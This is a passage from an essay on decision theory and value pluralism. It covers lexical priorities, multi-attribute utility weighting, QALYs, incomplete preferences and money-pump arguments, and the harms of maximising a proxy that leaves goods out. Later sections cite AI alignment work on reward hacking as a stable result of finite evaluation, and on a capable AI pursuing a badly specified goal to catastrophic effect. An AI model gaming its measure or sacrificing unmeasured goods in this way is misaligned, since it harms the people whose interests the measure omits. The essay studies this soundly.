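If she knew everything and still could not rank the options, vagueness seems the best explanation. We already have reason to think vagueness exists, and it explains why an extra year would settle the choice when 100 euros would not. But the case for it is not conclusive, and Chang may be right that it fails to explain why such choices are hard.

### Prohibitions and values that trump others

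Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids them to accept blood, and many refuse a transfusion even if they will probably die without it. A Witness may refuse just as firmly whether the transfusion would add one year of life or thirty. The shop owner, by contrast, might well give up her pilgrimage for another twenty years of life.

One explanation is that obedience to God trumps survival. According to James Griffin, one value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. He also saw a weaker relation, discontinuity, between life at very high and very low levels. Here, *enough* of one good outranks any amount of the other. For example, a person might hold that a basic level of mobility outranks any amount of chocolate, but that below that level enough chocolate could make up for a small loss of mobility.

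Griffin called both of these forms of incommensurability, but they still allow a ranking. Suppose a Witness can have an operation with a transfusion and live thirty years, an operation without blood and live ten, or no operation and live one. If obedience matters more to her than any amount of survival, she ranks the options by obedience and uses survival only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. The operation without blood comes first, no operation second and the transfusion last. Adding years to the transfusion option wouldn't change the ranking, because she judges that option definitely worse rather than finding the comparison unclear.

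The ban on blood may instead be a constraint, a rule that removes some options before she ranks the rest. The difference matters when breaking the rule once would prevent more breaches later. Suppose she knows that if she refuses blood today, fear will make her accept it twice next month. If she aims to accept blood as rarely as possible, she should accept it today. But if the ban is a constraint, she should refuse today and try to refuse next month as well.

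Some prohibitions allow exceptions when enough is at stake. Jewish law suspends most of its prohibitions, including the ban on working on the Sabbath, to save a life. Chang describes similar moderate theories of duty, where a duty outweighs good consequences up to a threshold but not when breaking it would prevent a nuclear war. An adviser therefore has to ask what a rule means to the person who follows it.

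A Jehovah's Witness may also believe that she would lose everlasting life by accepting a blood transfusion. She would be giving up a few years for endless ones, and even someone who valued only length of life could agree with her reasoning. The doctor would disagree with her about whether her belief is true, not about how to weigh different goods.

Raz thought that people can refuse to trade one good for another without judging it more valuable. Most people, for example, would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that regarding companionship and money as incommensurable is part of having that kind of relationship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that incomparability is symmetrical, but our attitudes here are not. People refuse to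 give up a friend for money, but they would gladly pay for a friendship if money could buy one. That looks more like a very strong preference for friendship, which she calls "emphatic comparability".

### What should someone do who is told to maximise?

If one treatment is always at least as good as the other, it makes sense to tell the shop owner's doctor to find the best one. This may be difficult, and more information or conversation may help. If the doctor can't find the answer, that doesn't mean there isn't one.

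If it is vague which treatment is better, more information will eventually stop helping. Broome's approach suggests that the patient may take any option that is best on at least one reasonable way of making her priorities precise. If *w* can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, she may choose either treatment. A doctor who picks a single value for *w* and reports the winner as "the best" is hiding a choice that the facts don't determine.

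If the treatments are on a par or incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, so nobody can choose the best one. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker rule, which allows a person to choose an option if no available alternative is better. Either treatment satisfies this rule, but someone who applies it separately to each of several choices can end up worse off than necessary. Chang accepts that it is rational to choose either of two options that are on a par, but she does not accept that reason can guide a choice between incomparable options.

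Even then, the doctor can rule some options out. Suppose a third hospital offers the same intensive treatment with the same results, but is twice as far away and costs more. The shop owner should reject it because it is worse than the nearer hospital in some ways and better in none, even if she can't rank it against the milder treatment at home. For a Witness, the doctor should first set aside every treatment that uses blood, and can then look for the one with the longest survival among the rest, if the patient wants to live as long as possible. A doctor who instead gives the ban a very large but finite weight will still recommend a transfusion once it offers enough extra years.

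## Can all of a person's goods be put into one number?

A doctor who gives each good a weight, even a badly chosen one, is trying to turn a whole life into a single score. Multi-attribute utility theory is a careful method for doing this, and its standard textbook is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An analyst lists everything that matters to the person, scores each option on every item, asks questions to find out each item's relative importance, and combines the results. The shop owner's score could include her grandson and the pilgrimage as well as her survival, so she could no longer complain that the doctor counts only years.

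Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes how the method has been used on problems as different as airports for Mexico City and treating cleft lip and palate. In the cleft palate study, 89 clinicians and 30 parents answered a questionnaire about cost, speech, hearing and appearance. Overall, the clinicians' priorities differed little from the parents', so professionals don't always weigh these goods wrongly.

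### How does an analyst find the weights?

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, illustrates a simple version of the method with buying a house. The buyer first scores the houses on each criterion, from 0 for the worst on offer to 100 for the best. The scores in between have to reflect strength of preference. If moving from the outskirts to the middle zone would please the buyer two-thirds as much as moving all the way to the centre, the middle zone gets 67.

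The next step is to compare the criteria using specific amounts, because whether saving money matters more than saving lives depends on how much money and how many lives. Morton therefore has the buyer imagine owning the worst possible house, which costs £220,000, stands on the outskirts, has no character and measures 500 square feet. A fairy godmother offers to improve one feature at a time from its worst level to its best. The buyer ranks these improvements, which analysts call "swings", and says how much each is worth compared with the first. In Morton's example, cutting the price to £120,000 gets a weight of 1, moving to the centre 0.85, an extra 200 square feet 0.5 and character 0.3.

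The analyst can check a weight by asking about a trade-off. Suppose the buyer prefers a small house at £120,000 to a large one at £220,000. The analyst raises the price of the small house until the buyer is indifferent between the two. If that happens at £180,000, the extra space must be worth as much to the buyer as the remaining £40,000 saving. If the buyer has already said that the increase to £180,000 uses up half the value of the original £100,000 saving, the extra space must be worth the other half.

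Each house's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. With Morton's figures, the winning house, which has a middling price and location, gets 173 points, against 148.5 for the most central house and 100 for the cheapest. A weighted sum can therefore select a compromise.

For the shop owner, the swings might be an extra year of life, keeping the guardianship, making the pilgrimage and keeping her savings. Suppose she gives the guardianship 100 points, the extra year 60, the pilgrimage 40 and the savings 20. The intensive treatment gets her only the extra year and scores 60, while the milder one gets her everything else and scores 160. These weights apply only to these amounts, so a doctor who says that survival matters most hasn't yet given it a weight. If the intensive treatment offered twenty extra years, she would give survival far more than 60 points, even though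 her values hadn't changed.

The questions are demanding, but they don't require mathematical training. Keeney asked similar questions of a nurse with a liberal arts degree who ordered blood for a Massachusetts hospital. The answers gave a reasonably good description of the nurse's priorities, and Keeney came to suspect that a willingness to think hard about consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

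### Does a single score mean a single good?

The method doesn't require the shop owner's 160 points to be an amount of some single thing that she really values. In decision theory, a function represents someone's preferences if it gives a higher number to whichever option the person prefers. If she prefers one holiday to a second and the second to a third, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 2, because only their order matters.

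Scores that reflect strength of preference also show how much more she prefers one option to another, but they still describe only her preferences. A hedonist may think that her preferences follow the amount of pleasure in each option. A pluralist may think that she cares about her grandson and her faith for separate reasons and has worked out how much of one she would give up for the other. Both could accept the same 160 points, so the score is not evidence for monism, and pluralism doesn't rule out such a score.

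### When is it right to add the scores?

Adding is right only if the goods don't interact in certain ways. The main requirement is preferential independence. A pair of goods is preferentially independent of the others if the person's trade-offs between the two don't depend on how much she has of the rest. Suppose the shop owner would give up 5,000 euros for a slightly milder course of drugs if she had lost guardianship of the boy, but not if she still had it, because she would need the money for his upbringing. Then health and money are not preferentially independent of the guardianship, and no fixed weights for the two would suit both cases.

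In Morton's example of interaction, extra space may be worth having in a cheap house, because the buyer will have money left for parties, but in an expensive one it may only mean more cleaning. Sometimes the analyst can remove an interaction by replacing two criteria with a more basic one. A buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but doesn't need both, can score houses on opportunities for exercise. If the shop owner wants savings and strength partly so that she can go on the pilgrimage, the analyst can score the pilgrimage itself and take care not to count that benefit again under money or health.

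Practitioners don't always check these conditions. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) observes that some published applications cite only preferential independence to justify adding scores, without mentioning the further assumptions about strength of preference. Without those assumptions, an additive score may still rank the options correctly, but the gaps between the totals don't show how strongly the person prefers one option to another.

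### An option that no weights select

Suppose the shop owner has a different set of options, and an analyst scores them out of ten for her health and her religious life. The intensive treatment gets 10 for health and 0 for religious life. A shorter course near her home gets 4 for each. No treatment gets 0 for health and 10 for religious life. The shorter course is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is better in one respect and at least as good in the other.

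Let *w* be the weight on health and 1 − *w* the weight on religious life. The intensive treatment then scores 10*w*, the shorter course 4, and no treatment 10(1 − *w*). The shorter course beats the intensive treatment only if *w* is below 0.4, and it beats no treatment only if *w* is above 0.6. No value of *w* meets both conditions, so no choice of weights selects the shorter course.

| | Weighted sum, *w* = 0.3 | Weighted sum, *w* = 0.5 | Weighted sum, *w* = 0.7 | Product of the scores | Lower score |
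|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter course (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| No treatment (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

On a graph, the shorter course lies below the straight line that joins the other two options. If it had scored 6 and 6, it would lie above the line, and any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. In a discussion of how developers train AI models, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the general result that a weighted sum can't reach the parts of the Pareto frontier (the set of all Pareto-optimal options) that curve inwards. The paper adds that in such a sum a high score on one dimension can hide a severe failure on another, as the intensive treatment's 10 does here.

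Rejecting the shorter course isn't always a mistake. If the scores reflect the strength of her preferences and the two goods don't interact, the shorter course gives her only two-fifths of the possible value of each, so she would do better with all of one. But if she thinks good health would be worth little to her without a religious life, and a religious life would be worth little without good health, the goods interact and the analyst shouldn't add their scores.

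Multi-attribute utility theory has a formula for this case. Keeney's version is for choices with uncertain results, where the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. It requires that her preferences between gambles on her health don't depend on how her religious life is going, and the same with the two goods exchanged. If that holds, then with *h* and *r* as her scores for health and religious life on a scale from 0 to 1, her utility is

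*k*₁*h* + *k*₂*r* + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*hr*.

Here *k*₁ is the utility of perfect health with no religious life, and *k*₂ is the utility of the reverse. If they add up to 1, the last term disappears and the formula is a weighted sum. But suppose she says that either good without the other is worth only a fifth as much as both together, so *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.2. The intensive treatment and no treatment then get 0.2 each. The shorter course gets 0.08 + 0.08 + (0.6 × 0.16) = 0.256, the highest of the three.

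The analyst may instead have scored the goods wrongly. Suppose the first few points of each good matter most to the person, so that a good's value to her grows with the square root of its score. The shorter course is then worth 2 on each good, while each alternative is worth about 3.16 on one good and 0 on the other. With equal weights the totals are 2 and 1.58, so an ordinary weighted sum now selects the shorter course, and the original result holds only for a fixed set of scores.

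Multiplying the scores, or looking only at the lower one, also selects the shorter course, but neither rule suits everybody. An atheist with no religious life would score zero under both rules, however healthy she was. Someone who looked only at the lower score would choose 4 for health and 4 for religious life over 10 and 3, giving up six points of health for one of religious life. The right formula depends on how the goods combine in a particular person's life, so the analyst has to ask about that as well as the weights.

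### Rankings with strict priorities

Morton states that a function can represent any complete and transitive ranking. (A ranking is transitive if a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.) This is true of any finite list of options, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that it can fail when goods vary continuously.

Suppose a man always prefers a life with more time for prayer, however little more, and uses income only to break ties. If a score represented his ranking, then for every amount of prayer, a life with a high income would score higher than one with a low income, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different amounts of prayer can't overlap, because he prefers more prayer with a low income to less prayer with a high one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each amount of prayer would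 need a fraction of its own. But the amount of prayer varies continuously, and a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions. So no score can represent his ranking, even though he can rank any two lives.

This rarely matters in practice, because a single score can rank his options if he measures prayer to the nearest minute and income to the nearest euro. A Jehovah's Witness either accepts blood or refuses it, so an analyst could give her 200 points for refusing and one for each year she lives. No transfusion adds 200 years to a life, so this score would correctly rank all her options whose outcomes are certain.

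Uncertainty is a bigger problem for this score. If an operation carries a 1% risk that the surgeons will give her blood, that risk lowers her expected score by 2 points, so the operation would still raise her expected score if it added more than two years to her life. But she might refuse that risk however many years the operation added. Raising the penalty for receiving blood from 200 points to a million would make the acceptable risk much smaller, but not zero.

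### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists already use a composite objective, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), in real decisions. It multiplies length of life by quality of life, where quality is 1 for full health and 0 for a state no better than being dead. Ten years at 0.7 give 7 QALYs and eight years at 0.9 give 7.2, so the shorter life scores slightly higher, although a doctor who counted only years would recommend the longer one.

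Morton explains why economists multiply the quality of a life extension by its length. If they added the two scores, an extension that lasted no time at all would still earn points for being healthy. To score the quality of a state such as blindness, researchers can ask a "time trade-off" question: how many years in that state would be as good as one year in full health? If someone says two, the state gets 0.5.

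Suppose that, in the shop owner's original choice, the intensive treatment gives her half a year at a quality of 0.2 and four and a half years at 0.8. That is 0.1 + 3.6 = 3.7 QALYs. The milder treatment gives her four years at 0.8, or 3.2 QALYs. The doctor would still recommend the intensive treatment, even after counting the six months of misery. The calculation leaves out the guardianship, the pilgrimage and the savings, except to the extent that losing them would damage her health.

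Even as a measure of health, the QALY may not reflect her own preferences. Health services usually take the quality figures from surveys of the general public, and she may mind a symptom more or less than most people do. A basic calculation also gives her fifth year the same value as her first if her health is the same in both, but the lung cancer patients who were so averse to dying during an operation gave more weight to the near future. The total is also the same whether the bad years come at the beginning or the end.

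Some of these faults are tolerable when the measure is used to divide a budget among thousands of patients, because a health service can't ask each of them about a grandson. But in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* (2024), the philosopher Anders Herlitz has doubts about even this use, describing "maximise expected QALYs per dollar" as a very restrictive rule because it often determines exactly what decision-makers should do. Herlitz suggests accepting that such criteria leave some options unranked, so that people can decide between them through public deliberation.

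### What if some rankings are missing?

Scoring every option ranks every pair of options, so someone who doesn't rank some pairs can't have such a score. Completeness is the condition that every pair is ranked. In decision theory, it usually applies to what a person prefers, not to what is better for them.

Completeness is one of four conditions in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The others are transitivity, continuity (which rules out strict priorities) and independence. Independence means that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% is the same in both. Someone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function.

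The founders of expected utility theory were uneasy about completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that it is "very dubious" whether this idealisation is even convenient. Robert Aumann, who made the first systematic study of utility without completeness in 1962, found the assumption "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people ought to choose. He showed that under suitable conditions a single utility function can still give the higher number to whichever option a person prefers. But it also gives different numbers to options between which the person has no preference, so nobody can recover the preferences from the numbers.

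A set of utility functions avoids that problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), proved that, under fairly general conditions, preferences that meet the other standard conditions correspond to such a set. A person likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility on every function in the set. This resembles a committee that acts only when it is unanimous. (McCarthy and colleagues show that for some very complicated ranges of options no suitable set exists.)

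The earlier model of the shop owner's vague priorities has one utility function for each value from 0.5 to 1.5 years of life that she might place on the guardianship and the pilgrimage. The intensive treatment scores higher on some of these functions and the milder one on others, so she prefers neither to the other.

Sets of functions have the awkward consequence that a person can prefer a gamble to a certain option without preferring any of the gamble's possible results to that option. Suppose a woman can't say whether an orange is worth half an apple, one and a half apples or something in between. She can have an apple and an orange for certain, or toss a coin for either two apples and a grape or two oranges and a grape. Whatever an orange is worth, the toss has the higher expected value, by exactly one grape, so she prefers it. Yet she prefers neither two apples and a grape nor two oranges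 and a grape to the certain pair.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this conflict is general. If enough preferences are missing, the independence condition is incompatible with the principle that one gamble can be preferable to another only if at least one of its possible results is preferable to at least one of the other's. The paper keeps that principle and gives up independence. Anyone who keeps the sets of functions has to accept the odd preference for the coin toss.

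### The money-pump argument for completeness

Some philosophers think missing preferences are irrational because an exploiter could use them to take a person's money. Johan Gustafsson gives the most careful version of this argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

Suppose the shop owner has a place booked for the intensive treatment. She has no preference between the two treatments, and a charge of 100 or 200 euros on either wouldn't change that, though she would rather have the same treatment without the charge. A broker offers to swap her booking for the milder treatment, and she may agree. The broker then offers to swap it back for 100 euros, and again she may agree, because she doesn't prefer the milder treatment to the intensive one with the charge. If she accepts both offers, she has paid 100 euros for the booking she already had.

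She can easily escape by refusing the second swap. Gustafsson agrees, but thinks she should refuse the first one, because taking it exposes her to a result worse than her booking and can't lead to anything she likes better. He then uses this principle of precaution to build a trap in which she seems *required* to pay.

The broker now makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the process. The first is to keep the intensive treatment and pay 100 euros. The second is to keep it and pay 200. The third is to have the milder treatment for free. If she refuses all three, she chooses between the intensive treatment for free and the milder one for 100 euros. She knows all this in advance and reasons backwards:

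1. At the final choice she has no preference, so she might take either option.
2. If she refuses the third offer, she might therefore end up paying 100 euros for the milder treatment, and she can't get anything she prefers to having it for free. Precaution requires her to accept the third offer.
3. The second offer is then a choice between the intensive treatment for 200 euros and the milder one for free. She has no preference, so she might accept.
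4. If she refuses the first offer, she might therefore pay 200 euros for the intensive treatment, and she can't get anything she prefers to having it for 100. Precaution requires her to accept the first offer.

So she pays 100 euros for a treatment she could have kept for nothing. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete. He claims only that a person's rationality shouldn't depend on the luck of not meeting such a broker, however unlikely the meeting may be.

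*There are no coherence theorems* replies that she can follow a rule of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she has refused the milder treatment for free, she won't later pay 100 euros for it, so she can safely refuse the third offer. If she has refused to pay 100 euros for the intensive treatment, she won't pay 200. She can turn down the first offer without risk, and the broker gets nothing.

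The rule never makes her act against a preference if her preferences are transitive and she plans ahead. Suppose it stops her from taking B because she has already refused A, which she prefers to B. This would go against her preferences only if all her other remaining options were worse than B. But then all her remaining options, including B, would be worse than A, and by planning ahead she would have known not to refuse A.

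Gustafsson answers that what she turned down earlier is a sunk cost, and that once the free milder treatment has gone, only the remaining options should matter. She has no preference between those. This doesn't seem a strong objection. Considering sunk costs is a mistake when it leads to a worse choice, as when someone sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. Here she has no preference for the rule to override, and she has to choose somehow. Remembering what she refused is no harder than tossing a coin, and it protects her savings.

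Others have argued that an agent that avoids such losses must in effect be maximising a utility function. *Why Not Subagents* makes one such argument, but a reply points out that it considers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. Under that rule, the agent doesn't plan ahead and turns down any trade that is worse than its current option on at least one of its utility functions.

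Even a successful money-pump argument would give the shop owner's doctor little help in choosing a treatment. The shop owner could protect herself from the broker by deciding that the guardianship and the pilgrimage are together worth 0.6 years of life, which favours the intensive treatment. She would be equally safe if she chose 1.4 years, which favours the milder one. The argument would show that she needs some complete ranking, but not which ranking matches her well-being.

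### Does having many goods rule out a single objective?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that if Isaiah Berlin was right about values, no consistent utility function can represent them completely. Such a function puts all options in one order, and Spizzirri reads Berlin as denying that this order exists. Spizzirri uses "value pluralism" both for this denial and for the claim that there are many goods. The conclusion follows only from the denial, since someone who believes there are many goods may still be able to rank every option.

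Spizzirri also criticises the fallback of keeping all the Pareto-optimal options without ranking them. Picking one still requires hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time, and human decisions don't scale. This is a serious difficulty for a system that makes millions of choices, but the shop owner has only one choice to make and can make it herself.

Having several goods therefore doesn't by itself rule out a single objective, but a missing ranking, a formula that doesn't fit the way a person's goods interact, or unknown weights can. The exact weights sometimes don't matter, and Morton advises analysts to vary them and see whether the result changes. In the shop owner's swing weights, the extra year is worth 60 points. It would have to be worth more than 160 for the intensive treatment to score higher, so her doctor doesn't need the exact figure. If the totals were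 close, they would need a better estimate, which may be hard to get because people's weights can depend on how the analyst asks the questions, as the Italian prostate patients' did.

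## What happens when the measure leaves some goods out?

With enough patience, an analyst could combine the shop owner's survival, grandson, savings and pilgrimage into one score. Most measures in daily use cover far less. A hospital can easily count the patients still alive after five years, but it keeps no record of the court hearings they missed. If somebody then tries to maximise the survival figure, the goods it leaves out may stay as they were, or they may be sacrificed to raise it.

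### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem for designers of AI systems, who can't list everything they care about. The mathematics doesn't require the optimiser to be a machine, so it also applies when the person with the incomplete list is a patient and the optimiser is her doctor.

In the model, a person cares about several goods and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so she can't have the most of everything at once, and each good has a minimum level. The optimiser has a proxy that depends on only some of the goods. The optimiser changes her situation, by whatever route, until the proxy is as high as possible.

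By Theorem 1, if this process settles, every good outside the proxy will be at its floor. To prove this, suppose the process settled while one of those goods, say her savings, was still above its floor. Reducing her savings slightly would free resources without lowering the proxy, and the optimiser could use them to increase a good that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it had not reached its highest value.

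Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this doesn't yet show that she is worse off. The goods in the proxy might matter so much that it was right to sacrifice the rest.

Their example is a website choosing what to show its users, but the same arithmetic applies to a person's life. Suppose the shop owner's well-being is the sum of her health, money, legal security and religious life. None of these can fall below zero, and their squares can total at most 100. The squares make each good harder to increase the more of it she has. Going from 2 to 3 takes 5 units of resources (9 − 4), while going from 9 to 10 takes 19 (100 − 81).

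She starts with 2 for health and 5 for each of the other three goods. The squares total 79, so 21 units of resources are unused. Her doctor now maximises health, using these first and then taking equally from the other goods.

| Health | Each of the other three | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first three points of health take nothing away from her other goods, and they raise her total to 20, the most that any combination can give. After that, each further gain in health reduces the other goods by more. When her health is at 5, a small gain reduces them by an equal amount, but at 8 the loss is 2.3 times the gain, and at 9 it is about 3.6 times. Her total falls below its starting level when health reaches about 8.8. A doctor who looked only at the health figure would see improvement throughout.

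In this example, leaving goods out is enough to cause the loss. The four goods count equally and share a unit, so every combination can be ranked and one is best. The doctor also weighs the included goods correctly.

### Can the loss be unlimited?

In the example, the shop owner can't end up below 10 because the floor is at zero. Theorem 2 covers cases where the floors are lower. It requires that, for any chosen level of well-being, she can't keep moving in one direction forever without running out of resources or dropping below that level. (In mathematical terms, the set of affordable situations at or above that level is compact.) If this holds, and at least one good outside the proxy can fall far enough, maximising the proxy will eventually take her below the chosen level. This is true of every fixed proxy that leaves out some goods and always rises with the ones it includes.

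The rule about squares can't illustrate this, because under it a debt of 5 would use up as many resources as savings of 5. A rule from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works better. Let *x* be her health and *y* her money, let well-being be *x* + *y*, and suppose that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Her best total is about 6.6, with about 3.3 each of health and money. If money can't fall below zero, a doctor who maximises health raises her health to 4.25 and leaves her with no money. If she can go 10 points into debt, her health rises to 4.32 and her total falls to −5.7. If she can go 100 points into debt, her health is still about 4.32, but her total is −95.7. The doctor keeps spending because the objective leaves out money, even though each further gain in health costs more than the last.

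Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain that losses like this tend to occur when each extra unit of a good, compared with the one before, adds less to well-being or requires giving up more of other goods. Without either effect, a narrow objective can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, a person can always trade a unit of one good for a unit of another that is worth twice as much. If health were the more valuable good, maximising health alone would be right, however deep in debt it left her.

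Neth has two objections to Theorem 2. First, the theorem shows only that maximising a proxy would be very bad if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. Second, its condition excludes any view on which there is a limit to how badly a life can go, but a proxy could plainly do harm even if there were such a limit. Both objections seem right for a single patient. People can go bankrupt, and they die, so it is doubtful that anyone's well-being can fall without limit. The shop owner's complaint against her doctor doesn't depend on an unlimited loss either.

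### Short of the best, or below the start?

Her complaint could mean that she is worse off than she might have been, or that she is worse off than before. Neth measures these losses separately. In the four-good example, maximising health leaves her with 10 points, which is 10 fewer than in the best possible life (20) and 7 fewer than she started with (17).

A person can end up with much less than she could have had without being worse off than before. Suppose an accident had left the shop owner with 2 of each good, a total of 8. Maximising health would then raise her total to 10. The doctor could truthfully tell her that she was better off than when she came in, although she had only half of what she could have had.

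Neth also gives a simpler condition under which she ends up worse off than she started. She must now have at least a little of some good outside the proxy, and every life open to her with that good at its floor must be worse than her present one. By Theorem 1, that good will fall to its floor if the doctor keeps maximising the proxy, so she will end up worse off than she is now. The condition holds in the example once her four goods total 20, because with no money the other three could total at most about 17.3.

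This argument has an advantage over Theorem 2 because it doesn't need a unit of well-being, or even a complete ranking of lives. The shop owner only needs to know that she prefers her present life to any available life in which the boy is gone altogether. She can know this even if she can't rank her two treatments.

Neth points out that maximising a proxy is the better choice when the loss from doing so is smaller than the burden of finding out what really matters. This is a good reason for a large health service to use crude measures such as the QALY, but a doctor with one patient can ask her what matters to her.

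### Effort moves to what someone measures

Few doctors are pure maximisers like the one described so far, but economists have modelled a milder version of the same problem. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well, rewarding the measured results draws effort away from the other tasks. The usual example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who spends less time on anything the tests don't cover as a result.

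Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI systems. They assume that the agent cares partly about the real goal and partly about the measure, that its effort is limited, and that each extra hour on a task achieves less than the one before. They prove that the agent will then give the unmeasured tasks less effort than is ideal, or at most the ideal amount, and that the overall result falls short of the best.

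Suppose a doctor has ten hours a week to divide between treating tumours and finding out what patients want. The two tasks matter equally, and the benefit of each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, so the ideal is five hours each. But the hospital measures only treatment. If the doctor gives equal weight to the hospital's measure and the patients' real interests, treatment counts towards both and gets a weight of 1, while finding out what patients want counts towards only the second and gets ½. The doctor then spends eight hours on treatment and two on finding out what patients want, for a total benefit of 4.24 instead of the ideal 4.47. A doctor who cared only about the measure would spend all ten hours on treatment, for a benefit of 3.16.

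Caring even partly about the patients therefore makes a large difference. The doctor neglects the unmeasured task but still does some of it, whereas the optimiser in Theorem 1 reduces every unmeasured good to its minimum.

Wang and Huang, who describe this distortion as inevitable, compare the result only with the ideal, so their proof doesn't show that patients would be better off if the hospital stopped measuring. Their model also fixes the total amount of effort, although a target can make people work harder. If the doctor spent two hours on each task before the hospital introduced its measure, the benefit was only 2.83, so patients gained from the change even though it distorted the doctor's priorities.

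### Goodhart's law

The general version of this worry is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s.

A proxy may be an excellent guide until someone tries to maximise it. In a survey of ordinary people, the healthier ones might also have more money, if only because people who fall ill can lose their jobs. A doctor couldn't infer from this that every way of improving a patient's health will also help her finances. The survey covers people who became healthy in the usual ways, which don't include selling the shop to pay for a distant hospital. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues formally that a correlation among past outcomes doesn't show that the policy with the highest proxy also has the highest value. The paper adds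 that not every proxy is harmful, since much depends on the measure and the available choices.

Theorem 1 suggests one reason why such correlations break down. The optimiser increases the proxy further by reducing the goods that used to rise with it.

A measure can also fail when nobody takes resources away from other goods, because choosing the highest score tends to select the largest error. Suppose the shop owner chooses the hospital with the best published survival rate. Each rate depends partly on the quality of treatment and partly on luck, such as a run of patients who weren't very ill. If outstanding hospitals are more common than extremely lucky ones, the top hospital is probably excellent. If extreme luck is more common, the hospitals at the top will mostly be lucky ones, and searching a longer list won't get her better treatment.

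In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) summarise recent mathematical work on optimising a proxy. Roughly, pushing the proxy higher remains useful when extreme values of the real goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, a case the researchers call "benign" Goodhart. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover only certain families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues also argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't tell in advance which case they are in, because nobody can write down the real goal. A patient is in a better position, since she can ask a hospital how ill its patients were.

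### When does a narrow objective do no harm?

In the worked example, the shop owner gained the first three points of health without giving up any other good, because they came from idle resources. Many medical decisions are like that. If a cheap pill with no side effects would lower her blood pressure, her doctor needn't ask about her religion before prescribing it.

A narrow objective is also safe when the other goods rise with it. A treatment that relieves her pain may let her work, sit through a hearing and walk to a shrine. If poverty would damage her health, even a doctor who cares only about health has a reason to protect her income. Then the proof of Theorem 1 no longer works, because taking away her money would lower the proxy. But this doctor has reason to protect her money only as far as it serves her health, and so would have no reason to protect the savings she wanted for the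 boy.

Someone who can't or won't push the proxy very far may also do no harm. The shop owner stays better off than at the start until her health reaches about 8.8, so a doctor who could raise it only to 8 would still do her some good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion for AI in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, the harm comes from pursuing the wrong objective with great competence. They observe that an untrained robot will probably just fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe, while a superintelligent robot with a badly chosen goal could rearrange the world to suit that goal.

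They also prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". It assumes that some courses of action are better than others even though they look equally good to someone who knows nothing. Then, however little information about a person's preferences a proxy may carry, some proxy, optimised to some moderate level, will do better than acting without any information. The theorem shows that a safe and useful level exists but gives no way to find it. Doctors usually have only a few treatments available, which limits how far they can optimise. As medicine offers more treatments that extend survival slightly while sacrificing much else, a doctor with the same narrow objective could do more damage.

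### Protecting the other goods

The most obvious remedy is to forbid the optimiser to change anything outside the proxy. This works perfectly in the worked example. With the other three goods held at 5, health can rise only to 5, and she ends up at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction, a suitable proxy can rise only if well-being does too.

The restriction can also rule out good trades. Suppose she starts with 1 for health, 9 for money and 3 for each of the others. The squares already total 100, so her health can't improve unless she gives something up. The restriction forbids that, so her total stays at 16, even though she would do much better to spend some of the money on her health.

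Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore suggest changing the objective along the way. At each stage the optimiser trades only two goods against each other, the one where a unit of resources would now add the most well-being and the one where it adds the least, and leaves the rest alone. In this example those are the goods she has least and most of:

1. Trading money for health until they are equal gives her about 6.4 of each, for a total of 18.8.
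2. Trading some of that health for legal security brings both to 5, for a total of 19.4.
3. Trading some of the remaining money for religious life brings both of those to 5, for a total of 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions about how the goods combine, a series of narrow objectives, each covering only two goods, always leads to the best outcome for a person.

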